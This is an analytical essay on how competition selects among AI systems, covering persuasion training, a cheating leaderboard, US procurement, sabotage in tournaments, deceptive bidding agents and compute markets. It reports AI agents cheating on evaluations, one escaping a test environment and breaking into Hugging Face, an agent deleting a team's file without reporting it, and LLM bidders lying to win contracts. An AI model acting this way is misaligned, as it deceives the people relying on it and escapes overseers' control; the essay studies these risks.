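Even without luck, the winner of a vote may have a trait that nobody wanted. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, statements for election candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people played by GPT-4o mini chose between them. El and Zou trained the model on the message that the majority preferred and discarded the other. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of both messages.

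They then tested the models on new products, candidates and stories, and used GPT-4o to look for false or misleading claims. The next table gives the results for text feedback. A model that tied with the untrained model would get 50 per cent of the votes.

| Task and model | Votes won against the untrained model | Misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
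| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading content increased in five of the six cases, despite instructions to be truthful. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. The exception was the trained Llama model's social media posts, which became more accurate. El and Zou also found that populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour became more common in both models.

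The 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts started from a low base, going from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the sales gain raised deceptive marketing by 5.7 per cent. The gain in persuasion seems to carry over to people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

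Choosing one of two messages is soft selection, much like an α of 1 in Morgan and Steiglitz's model. But the experiment doesn't show that the contest caused the misleading claims. A pitch that invents an attractive feature could also have done well if El and Zou had kept every message the audience scored above a fixed mark. They also compared the trained models with untrained ones, not with models trained on randomly chosen messages, so some of the change may come from the training process.

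Some of the trained models' election messages attacked the "radical progressive left", but this didn't harm the competing message, which was always for the same candidate. The attack could win votes only by making its own message more appealing.

### Ranking models by how rarely they cheat

Tests with absolute scores can reward dishonesty too. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. A model that exploits a flaw in a test may appear to have solved a difficult task and so rise in a ranking. Cheating can also harm outsiders. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face,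 a company that hosts AI models.

A leaderboard can also reward honesty. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which ranks 20 models by how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

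| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also held the top two positions on the Intelligence Index in November, so a high rank for capability doesn't require frequent cheating. The cheating score is absolute, and every model could score zero. But if customers chose whichever model cheated least, developers would have a reason to keep reducing cheating even after their models had become fairly honest. A customer who required a rate below 5 per cent would treat the first four models in the table as equals.

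The tracker is too new to have had much effect on which models people use. Developers may also learn to do well on it without making their agents more honest in general. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which prevents models from memorising them, but an agent that cheated only when it thought nobody was testing it would still get a good score.

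## Contracts that go to a single vendor

A government contract brings its winner money and users, which a high leaderboard rank may not. An agency buying an AI system usually applies hard selection and then soft selection. It first rules out vendors that fail its security checks or that the law bars it from using. It then compares the remaining bids and, if there is only one contract, picks one.

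### How US agencies choose

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) governs most US federal purchases. Part 15 covers purchases in which an agency asks for proposals and may negotiate over them. Under *15.101-2 Lowest price technically acceptable source selection process* (2026), officials check whether each proposal meets the minimum requirements, without ranking proposals by quality, and choose the cheapest one that does. *15.101-1 Tradeoff process* (2026) describes the other common method, which allows an agency to choose a proposal that is neither the cheapest nor the most highly rated.

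The FAR Council, which writes the regulation, is replacing all of it. The council proposed a new Part 15 on 18 September 2026, took comments until 19 October and gave no date for the final version, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*. Nearly all agencies already use an interim text, which the Defense Department adopted in March through its *Class Deviation* (2026). The interim text keeps both methods, according to a comparison by the law firm Crowell & Moring. It also describes a third, in which the most highly rated proposal wins if its price is fair and reasonable.

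Both texts require agencies to avoid the lowest-price method for information technology services as far as practicable, and the Defense Department has a similar rule. Most large purchases of AI services should therefore compare quality as well as price.

### Four bids for one contract

Suppose a federal agency wants one AI assistant to write notes for its clinics, and no more than 2 per cent of the notes may contain errors. Four vendors are legally eligible. The agency treats each extra tenth of a percentage point in the error rate as being as bad as paying another $250,000 a year. This formula makes the comparison easier to follow, though real officials use judgement instead.

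| Vendor | Price per year | Notes with errors | Price plus cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | $3m | 2.4% | $9m |
| Birch | $6m | 0.8% | $8m |
| Cedar | $9m | 0.5% | $10.25m |
| Elm | $4m | 1.8% | $8.5m |

Under the lowest-price method, Ash exceeds the error limit and Elm wins. Elm gets no credit for making fewer errors than the limit allows, and it would lose if an improvement raised its price above Birch's. This method favours vendors that cut costs while staying just within the limit.

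Birch wins under a tradeoff. It charges $2 million more than Elm, but its lower error rate is worth $2.5 million to the agency. Cedar is even more accurate, but it charges $3 million more than Birch for an improvement worth only $750,000. Cedar would win if the agency took the highest-rated proposal and considered $9 million a fair price.

The choice of method also affects which vendor could gain by harming another. Under the lowest-price method, Birch would win if Elm's error rate rose to 2.1 per cent. Under a tradeoff, Elm would win if Birch's rose to 1.1 per cent. Cedar would gain nothing in either case. The runner-up would take the whole contract, so it has the strongest reason to harm the leader, and the earlier condition h > (N − 1)c doesn't apply here.

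A change in the eligibility rules can remove a rival just as effectively. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended barring Chinese AI models from federal contract work, as The Record reported that month. If Elm's assistant ran on a Chinese model, such a bar would exclude it however few errors it made. Birch would then win under the lowest-price method, and the agency would pay $2 million a year more. Under a tradeoff Birch would win with or without the bar. Elm's bid had limited Birch's price to $6.5 million, but without Elm, Birch could charge almost $8.25 million before losing to Cedar.

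The chairs' recommendation isn't law, but the FAR Council has proposed a new Part 40, which according to the law firm Pillsbury would bring security prohibitions and exclusions into a single structure. For some information technology, DoD also requires contracting officers to include supply chain risk among the factors they evaluate, so the same security concern can either exclude a vendor or lower its rating.

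### From one cloud contract to four

In 2018 the Defense Department invited bids for JEDI, a cloud computing contract that would go to a single company and could run for ten years and be worth up to $10 billion. Oracle and IBM failed to meet the minimum requirements, which left Amazon and Microsoft. Microsoft won in October 2019. Amazon challenged the award in court, a judge halted the work in February 2020, and the department cancelled the contract in July 2021 without awarding it to another company.

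The department replaced JEDI with the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC). In December 2022 it gave contracts to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, with a combined limit of $9 billion and an expected end date in June 2028. Oracle had failed to qualify for JEDI. The four companies compete for individual orders. Selection among them is still soft, because an order that goes to one is not available to the others, but each contest is for much less money.

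The department also chose several suppliers for advanced AI. Albon (2025) reports in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to develop AI workflows for national security missions. Each agreement was worth up to $200 million, and an award to one company didn't prevent an award to another. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that xAI's and OpenAI's chatbots had joined Google's in a department-wide portal by the end of August 2026. The fourth company, Anthropic, was ceasing to be a supplier.

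### Who took over Anthropic's work

In March 2026 the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. An appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). A month earlier, a judge in San Francisco had struck down a parallel designation made under a different law and blocked a government-wide ban on the company.

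Anthropic lost its military work because of its own conditions of use, not because a rival had a better model. This is hard selection, and it favours vendors that place fewer restrictions on the military. The work remained, so rivals could gain from Anthropic's exclusion.

Anthropic's rivals seem to have benefited when the Pentagon dropped it. *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reports that small defence AI companies were soon getting calls from generals and investors. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), citing the BBC, reports that the department expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI, and that military use of OpenAI's tools grew.

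This suggests a high diversion ratio but isn't enough to calculate one. Rivals would probably have gained some military work anyway, since the department was already expanding its use of AI. Anthropic estimates its lost business at billions of dollars, but that figure doesn't measure what rivals gained. Better figures may be hard to get, since The Intercept had to sue for records of the military's dealings with the four companies (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*).

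### Why larger prizes encourage sabotage

In economics, a tournament is a contest in which rewards depend on rank. In 1981 Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen analysed tournaments among workers, and in 1989 Lazear extended the theory to workers who can sabotage each other.

In a simple version with two equal contestants, each one's result is its own effort, minus the other's sabotage, plus luck. Let Δ be the gap between the winner's prize and the loser's. If each extra unit of lead raises the chance of winning by g, a unit of effort is worth gΔ. A unit of sabotage is worth the same, because lowering a rival's result by one widens the lead as much as raising one's own. If effort e costs ke²/2 and sabotage s costs ms²/2, each contestant does more of both until the next unit costs as much as it is worth:

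e = gΔ/k and s = gΔ/m

A larger gap therefore increases both. The next table uses g = 0.01, k = $10,000 and m = $50,000, which makes sabotage five times as costly as effort.

| Prize gap | Effort | Sabotage | Average result | Each contestant's costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | 10 | 2 | 8 | $0.6m |
| $20m | 20 | 4 | 16 | $2.4m |

Both contestants still have an even chance of winning, so their sabotage gains them nothing overall. Lazear concluded that employers may do better with smaller pay gaps when workers can harm each other. But tournaments have advantages, for example when the same luck affects every contestant.

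Splitting a contract reduces what is at stake in each contest. Suppose a vendor can raise its chance of winning by 10 percentage points if it spends $1 million on damaging a rival. If a single contract would bring $20 million in profit, the damage is worth $2 million to the vendor. If the agency splits the contract into 20 orders with $1 million of profit each, damage that affects only one order is worth $100,000. But an attack on the rival's reputation might affect all 20 orders, which would make it worth $2 million again.

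### Evidence from people

Professional golf offers evidence on effort, since golfers have few ways to interfere with each other. Ronald Ehrenberg and Michael Bognanno found in 1990 that an extra $100,000 in prize money at US men's tournaments lowered players' scores by about 1.1 strokes over 72 holes. The tournaments divided their prize money in similar proportions, so a larger total also meant larger gaps between ranks. Jonathan Orszag later studied the 1992 season and found no clear effect.

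Christine Harbring and Bernd Irlenbusch tested sabotage in a laboratory experiment published in 2011. Participants chose more effort and more sabotage when the gap between prizes was larger. They chose less sabotage when the instructions called it sabotage.

Sabotage can cancel out the benefit of a prize. Jeffrey Carpenter, Peter Hans Matthews and John Schirm paid people $1 for each envelope they prepared and, in some sessions, offered a $25 bonus for the highest output. When participants assessed each other's work, those competing for the bonus were more likely to mark their rivals down. The bonus then did not increase effort, apparently because people expected unfair marks.

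Something similar happened in football when leagues began awarding three points for a win instead of two, which doubled the gap between a win and a draw. Luis Garicano and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta found that Spanish teams put more effort into attacking but also committed more fouls and scored no more goals. The evidence from workplaces is weaker because researchers can't easily observe sabotage. Robert Drago and Gerald Garvey surveyed Australian workers and found that those with strong promotion incentives were less willing to let colleagues use their tools, but workplaces with such incentives may differ in other ways.

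AI companies can respond to prizes much as these people did, because their managers know roughly what a contract is worth. They have fewer opportunities for sabotage, since bidders don't normally handle each other's proposals. A company could more realistically hold back a rival by lobbying over eligibility or challenging an award in court, though either can also be a legitimate response to a problem.

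AI agents may not respond to the size of a prize at all. An agent that writes the same bid for a $1 million contract as for a $20 million one won't become more aggressive when the prize is larger. Harmful behavior could still spread if a developer copied the agents that won most, since the number of copies would then act as the prize. Agents that do respond to prize size may respond as differently as the Gemini and Claude agents did when Vallinder and Hughes let them destroy each other's resources.

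### When AI agents write the bids

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying and colleagues had language-model agents compete in pairs for a client's business. In each of the 50 scenarios, the bidders had a reason to misstate their abilities. In one, a client needs an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One developer would charge $3,500 but needs 21 days, while the other needs 10 days but charges at least $6,500. GPT-4o played the client and had to rely on what the bidders told it. It also played an auditor that compared their statements with the facts.

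One of the two bidders then reviewed a session and rewrote its own instructions once. The table gives the ranges across six models when the bidders' instructions didn't mention deception.

| | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with at least one falsehood | 84–94% | 90–98% |
| Turns with a falsehood | 36–64% | 48–78% |
| Sessions won | 2–10% | 20–48% |

The agents were already lying in most sessions before the rewriting made deception more frequent. Their win rates rose much more than their falsehoods did, and some of the increase in wins may come from more persuasive writing. Explicit permission to deceive made the original agents lie more but barely changed how often they won.

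The low win rates at the start are puzzling because the client was told to name one of the two bidders the winner, yet for each model the bidders together won only 4 to 12 per cent of the original sessions. Ying and colleagues don't explain what happened in the rest. If the client rejected both bids, the rewritten agents may have won mostly contracts that would otherwise have gone to nobody, and this market would be closer to hard selection than it appears.

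In a smaller test with three models and ten scenarios, the researchers told some agents to improve without lying. Gemini then won every session. But the guided Gemini and Kimi agents made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session, more than the average of about 3.7 for agents without guidance. The test therefore doesn't show how well a truthful bidder would have done.

Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, but they didn't test whether honest bidders could spread among deceptive ones. Each agent only revised its own instructions, so the study shows individual bidders learning rather than selection across a population.

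The client also had no way to check the bidders' claims, and lying had no consequences after the award. In the clinic tender, Ash could win under either of the two common methods by claiming an error rate of 1.9 per cent instead of its real 2.4. The agency could prevent this by using its own recordings to test every assistant before choosing one.

### After the award

Once a vendor has the contract, its rivals may matter little for years. Suppose Birch, which is only $500,000 a year better than Elm, wins the clinic contract for five years. Moving the clinics to another assistant would cost $10 million, or $2 million a year over the contract. Birch could let its error rate rise from 0.8 to 1.8 per cent before the agency would save money by switching. Switching would be even harder to justify later in the contract, with fewer years left to recover the $10 million.

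The 2 per cent limit would then be the main pressure on Birch, provided that the agency kept checking, so selection that was soft during the tender would now be hard. Birch's vendor can also replace the assistant with a new version, which takes over all the clinics without competing for them. An early win can keep a lineage in use even if its later versions would have lost the tender, unless the contract requires the agency to test each new version.

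Anthropic's removal shows how slow switching can be even when the buyer is determined. The Defense Department planned to remove the company's products by the end of August 2026, but Anthropic's model Claude was part of several systems, including Maven Smart System, a data platform run by Palantir. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department was still moving its classified work in mid-September, six months after the designation, although three rivals had held agreements with the department since 2025. 정 reports that the department didn't stop using Claude until about October. An agency that was only mildly dissatisfied would probably have kept the product.

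When a contract comes up for renewal, the current vendor may still have an advantage. The Department of Defense requires contracting officers to consider past performance in negotiated purchases of information technology worth more than $1 million. This rewards vendors that did good work, but newcomers have less past work to show.

A longer contract also increases the gap between winning and losing, which gives vendors more reason both to work hard and to sabotage rivals during the tender. Agencies can let rivals compete again sooner by using shorter contracts or the phased purchases described in the interim FAR text, with separate awards at different stages. They would then have to run more tenders, and a vendor that expected to lose its place within a year would have less reason to adapt its product to the clinics.

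## Fixed compute budgets

Compute is fixed in the short term, so competition for it is likely to involve soft selection. Candidate models compete for compute within a training run, projects compete for it within a laboratory, and companies compete to buy chips.

### Copying the winners

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, described an early method that fills a fixed number of places by rank. Before training a neural network, developers have to choose hyperparameters, which are settings such as how much each training step changes the weights. Instead of choosing one set, the researchers trained a whole population of models at once, each with its own settings and its own share of the hardware. One version works as follows:

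1. Each model trains for 1 to 10 million steps.
2. The program ranks the models by their average reward in their last ten attempts at the task.
3. Each model in the bottom 20 per cent gives way to a copy of a model drawn at random from the top 20 per cent. The copy has the same weights and hyperparameters.
4. The program multiplies each of the copy's hyperparameters by 0.8 or 1.2, and training continues.

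With 40 models, copies of the top eight replace the bottom eight, and the 24 in the middle carry on unchanged. If the eighth model failed, the ninth would take its place in the top group, so δ is 1. On a set of 3D navigation and puzzle games, the best model trained this way averaged 106 per cent of human performance, compared with 93 per cent for the best model from 40 random sets of hyperparameters. In the strategy game StarCraft II, the gain was only from 36 to 39 per cent.

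Copies can inherit the benefits of luck here, unlike offspring in the model by Talyigás and colleagues. A model that happens to find a good route early in training learns from it, and copying its weights also copies what it learned. Jaderberg and colleagues count this as an advantage of the method. But a model can also do well in its last ten attempts by chance, and a copy doesn't inherit that. In another version, the program therefore compares each model with one other, drawn at random, and copies the other only if the other's lead is statistically significant.

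The model in ninth place would have benefited if the eighth got worse, but it could not cause this because each model played its own games. Under a rank rule, harming rivals helps a candidate only if candidates can affect each other's scores. If the models had played against each other, or if one model's heavy memory use could have slowed another's training, a trait that harms rivals could have spread.

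### Keeping every candidate that is good enough

In 2010 Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed a different approach, in which a candidate has to meet a minimal criterion before it can reproduce. Brant and Stanley (2017), in *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, applied the idea to mazes and the neural networks that solve them. As Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) explain in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, a network has to solve at least one maze, and a maze has to be solvable by at least one network. A network gains no further advantage by solving more than one maze.

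This would be hard selection if the population could grow without limit. Suppose a run starts with 100 networks, every network has one offspring per round, and half of the offspring meet the criterion. The population grows by half each round, passing 10,000 in the twelfth round and 330,000 in the twentieth. At some point the developer doesn't have enough compute to run them all, and the program has to remove networks that have met the criterion.

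One solution is a queue, in which the oldest networks leave first. Suppose there are 1,000 places. If 100 new networks qualify each round, each network stays for ten rounds. If rival lineages improve and 200 qualify, a network of the same quality as before stays for only five. Removing networks at random has the same effect on average. Neither method compares the networks' quality, but selection is soft again, as it was when the surviving juveniles drew lots for places. Lineages whose offspring qualify more often make up more of the population.

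A network could then gain by harming its rivals, but with 1,000 equal competitors, it would have to do more than 999 times as much damage as it suffered. Under a rank rule, a candidate just below the cutoff could gain a place by doing far less damage.

POET combines a threshold, a ranking and a queue in a single program. It creates obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers and pairs each course with one walker. A new course qualifies if its walker scores between 50 and 300, which rules out courses that are much too hard or too easy. If too many qualify, those whose walkers score lowest are added first. Once the list of courses is full, the oldest leave "as in a queue". A walker from another course can also take over a course by scoring higher on it than the current walker.

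Even a random draw can favour some traits over others. *Plasticity and Evolvability Under Environmental Variability* (Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2022) simulated populations spread over up to 100 habitats. When conditions were stable and the fittest individuals in the whole population were the most likely to reproduce, very few individuals could tolerate a wide range of conditions. Individuals with this wide tolerance persisted when each habitat had a limited number of places, filled at random from those able to survive there, because an individual that could live in several habitats had a chance in several draws.

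A shared food supply can also limit the number of agents. *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023) describes a simulation in which thousands of agents reproduce by meeting a minimal criterion, and their energy depends on what they eat. Food grows back mostly where some is left, so agents that eat too much can strip an area bare. An agent may then fail to meet a fixed standard because its neighbours ate first. These agents can directly affect whether their rivals qualify, unlike the networks waiting in a queue.

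### Evolving computer programs

Recent systems use language models to evolve computer programs. *EvoMaestro* (2026) describes the cycle they share. The system picks one or more stored programs as parents, has a language model edit or combine them, tests the result and stores it. Storing a program takes few resources, but every new program requires a call to the language model and a test, so programs compete for a limited number of turns as parents.

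*AgenticEvolve* (2026) keeps every attempt in its archive, including the failures, but the summary it gives the language model lists only the leading programs. It chooses these by sorting programs into a grid by features such as complexity, with one program per cell. *RankEvolve* (2026) uses a similar grid, in which the first program of an unusual kind takes an empty cell without having to beat a rival. Any later program of that kind must score strictly higher than the one in the cell to replace it.

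Other systems limit the whole population. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) keeps up to 25 programs by default, in five groups, and a separate archive of the best ten. *T-GADE* (2026) keeps every eligible candidate until there are more than a set number, then removes one at a time. Except at its strictest setting, it considers both quality and similarity to other candidates. A place that one candidate fails to win stays empty while the population is below the limit but goes to another candidate once the population is full, so δ can go from 0 to 1 during a single run.

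*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) gives a formula for choosing parents by rank. The chance of choosing the program ranked r is proportional to 1/r^α, where α sets how strongly the system favours the top programs. (This α is unrelated to the one in Morgan and Steiglitz's model.) The table shows the results for ten programs.

| α | First program's chance | Second program's chance | Second program's chance if the first drops out |
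|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 11% |
| 1 | 34% | 17% | 35% |
| 2 | 65% | 16% | 65% |

If the first program drops out, all the remaining programs benefit equally when α is 0, but the second program's chance quadruples when α is 2. The system's alternative formula spreads the turns more widely, partly by giving less weight to programs that already have many offspring. A program with four offspring gets a fifth of the weight of an equally good program with none.

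Usually the system tests each program by itself, so programs can't lower each other's scores. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial exception, a system that evolves language models. It merges existing models to make new ones and discards any that write gibberish. It then keeps the best model and those whose abilities differ most from those of the models that outperform them, up to a fixed number. Another language model writes new test tasks, making them harder when the current models do well and easier when they struggle. A strong model can therefore make the tests harder for its rivals, and one that failed on purpose could help to keep them easy. Dai and colleagues don't report any model failing on purpose.

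In AgenticEvolve, agents write descriptions of their programs, and agents in other groups read some of these before deciding which programs to borrow. A misleading description could lead another agent to reject a good program. But the system selects programs, not the agents that describe them, so selection wouldn't spread a habit of writing misleading descriptions.

### Projects in the same laboratory

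Suppose a laboratory cancels a project that uses 1,000 chips it owns and 1,000 it rents by the month. Other projects take over the owned chips, but the laboratory stops renting the rented ones, so δ is 0.5. If the laboratory had a fixed rental budget and let other projects use the rented chips too, δ would be 1.

Unlike programs in a grid, projects can affect each other in many ways. Teams may share data, wait in the same queue for chips and comment on each other's results. When the director moves chips to whichever projects look best, a team can gain from a poor review of a rival, as the people competing for a bonus did in the experiment by Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm. No one seems to have published a study of how often this happens in AI laboratories. This competition would select among AI systems only if the winning project's weights, code or design went into later models.

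### Seven agents sharing one resource

Agents may also have to share capacity that nobody allocates. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied this with seven agents running small language models of 124 to 410 million parameters. In each of 500 rounds, every agent either tried to use a shared resource or held back. The resource represented something like a group of charging points or a radio channel. Johnson varied its capacity from one agent to six and repeated each set-up 20 times.

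An agent gained a point if it tried to use the resource when there was enough capacity for all who tried, or if it held back when there wasn't. Otherwise it lost a point. The agents didn't know the capacity. Their models predicted the next round's demand from the numbers in recent rounds, and a separate program worked out the chance that demand would stay within capacity. Agents called followers tended to try when this chance was high, and anti-followers tended to do the opposite. In some versions, the agents could also adjust how closely they followed the prediction, or form groups with similar agents.

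The ratio of capacity to agents mattered most. When it was below about 0.5, the simplest agents overloaded the resource least often. Above 0.6, agents that ran on different models and learned from experience almost never overloaded it. In a test with 15 agents, forming groups reduced overloads by 11.9 percentage points at a ratio of 0.40 but increased them by 8.9 points at 0.67. Johnson attributes this to group size. The seven agents usually split into two opposing groups of three and a single agent, which limits how many act together when capacity is scarce but leaves some capacity unused when there is plenty.

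When the resource had room for only one of the seven agents, the most sophisticated agents overloaded it in 91.5 per cent of rounds, yet the followers among them won 84.2 per cent of the time. At least nine in ten of those wins must have come in overloaded rounds, when agents won by holding back from using the resource, so the followers can't have got much use out of it.

The comparison with the simplest agents is also less fair than it looks. Each of them tried to use the resource at random, with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents. If seven such agents shared a resource with room for one, they would overload it in about 26 per cent of rounds. But their designer had built in the correct ratio, which the other agents did not know. The study is therefore better evidence for telling agents the capacity than for using less intelligent agents. However, Johnson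 cites another experiment in which GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse at the same game than the small models.

Johnson didn't remove or copy any agents, so the experiment doesn't show selection. But the scoring suggests what might happen if a developer copied the agents that did best relative to the others. Suppose the capacity is five and five of the other six agents try to use the resource. The seventh loses a point whether it tries or holds back. If it holds back, the others score a total of 4. If it tries, it overloads the resource and they score a total of −4, so it can improve its relative position without lowering its own score. With a capacity of two and two others trying, an attempt by the seventh agent would raise the others' total from −2 to 2. Copying the relative winners could therefore encourage overloads when capacity is plentiful, which is when Johnson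 found the fewest overloads.

### Chips and memory

For companies buying hardware, the number of places is nearly fixed in the short run, because chip factories can make only so much at once. According to figures from the market research company IDC, reported in Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026), supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of the available memory capacity. IDC expects smartphone prices to rise by about 29 per cent on average in 2026, and shipments of both phones and PCs to fall by about 14 per cent.

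Even when supply is fixed, δ among AI companies can be below 1, because they also compete with phone and PC makers. Suppose AI companies buy 50 of every 100 units of memory, and one of them, Ash, buys 10. If Ash cancels its order and the remaining buyers split those 10 units in proportion to what they already buy, other AI companies get about 4.4 units and everyone else gets about 5.6, so δ is about 0.44. It would be higher if AI companies outbid the phone makers, as they seem to have been doing.

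In the long run, suppliers can build more factories. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had together committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by late October, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The first four planned as much as $740 billion in capital spending for 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Their 2025 total was about $410 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*.

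These sums give suppliers a good reason to expand, but they don't show how much the supply of chips will grow. The $3 trillion includes energy, leases of up to 30 years and some spending unrelated to AI. Higher prices may also account for part of the increase in annual spending. IDC expects phone and PC shipments to fall again in 2027, which suggests that memory will stay scarce for at least another year. A δ measured in 2026 could therefore be too high for a later year with more factories.

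A company that buys chips early may want to use them, keep them from a rival, or both. Suppose Ash buys chips a year before it can use them, and interest and falling resale value cost it $50 million. This leaves its rival Birch short of chips, and Birch loses $100 million in profit from customers it can't serve. If Ash picks up 60 per cent of that profit, it gains $60 million and comes out $10 million ahead. But if half of the chips would otherwise have gone to companies in other industries, Birch loses only $50 million. Ash then gains only $30 million, so it ends up $20 million worse off. If the supplier has spare chips for Birch, Ash loses the whole $50 million.

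If Ash can put the chips to profitable use at once, the purchase makes sense even if Birch loses nothing. Birch may still go short, but only as a side effect. Total spending can't distinguish this from buying chips to keep them from Birch. Better evidence of that motive would be chips that sit idle while rivals are short of them, or contracts that stop a supplier from selling to anyone else.

Buying chips doesn't always keep them from rivals. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle rent out computing power, and their customers include other AI companies. A rival that can't buy its own chips may still be able to train its models on rented ones, but it then depends on a competitor for price and capacity.

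## Whether growing demand for AI makes selection hard

Customers for AI, unlike chips, have been plentiful. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) puts companies' spending on AI at $177 billion for the year, more than four times the previous year's total. Menlo has invested in Anthropic and so has a reason to favor large figures, but the market has clearly grown quickly. When new customers keep arriving, a system can succeed without displacing a rival, as long as it is good enough to be worth paying for. Selection would then be hard, and harming rivals would be a waste of effort.

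Suppose Ash has 50 of the 100 clinics that use an assistant. The market then triples to 300 clinics, and Ash's share falls to 30 per cent. Ash now has 90 clinics, 80 per cent more than before. It would have fewer clinics than it started with only if its share fell below 17 per cent.

OpenAI's quarterly revenue nearly tripled in a year, reaching $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Anthropic's revenue that quarter was $16.8 billion, as Wheatley (2026) reports in *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026* (2026) implies that it had been about $1.4 billion a year earlier. OpenAI's share of the two companies' combined quarterly revenue therefore fell from roughly 70 per cent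 to 37 per cent.

### Making a profit or beating the competition

The economist Armen Alchian gave this argument its classic form in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He wanted to explain how markets favour some firms over others even if no manager knows how to maximise profits. He argued that firms survive if they make a profit and disappear if they make losses: "Realized positive profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success and viability."

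He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random, when only one road has petrol stations. The travellers on that road keep going and the rest run out of fuel. This is hard selection, because a traveller's progress depends on the road, not on the other travellers. Selection would become soft if the stations had only enough petrol for a hundred cars.

*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) opens its survey of later work with Alchian's passage about profits. Alchian's next paragraph is less helpful to the argument from growth, because there he writes that profits go to firms that are better than their actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone loafs.

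The two passages are consistent once we account for prices. Suppose it costs Birch $80 a month to serve a clinic, and the going price is $100. Birch makes a profit at that price, however efficient Cedar is. But if Cedar can serve a clinic for $60 and has room for more customers, it may cut its price to $75. Birch then has to match it and loses $5 a month on every clinic, although its product and costs haven't changed. Rapid growth in demand can protect Birch for a while, because Cedar has little reason to cut prices when it has more new customers than it can handle.

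That protection seems to have been weakening in 2026. *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, by the expense-management company Ramp, used the company's spending records and found that the average price businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 about six months later. OpenAI and Anthropic had cut prices, and many businesses had moved to cheaper models. At the lower price, a supplier has to sell about 69 per cent more tokens to earn the same revenue.

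Even if every firm survives, firms may copy only the most successful. Alchian thought that imitation is the economic counterpart of heredity, and that firms imitate whatever the visibly successful ones have in common. A boom could therefore produce the same mixture of hard selection for survival and soft selection for copying as the twenty-agent market that Pilgrim and colleagues ran.

### Growth and diversion

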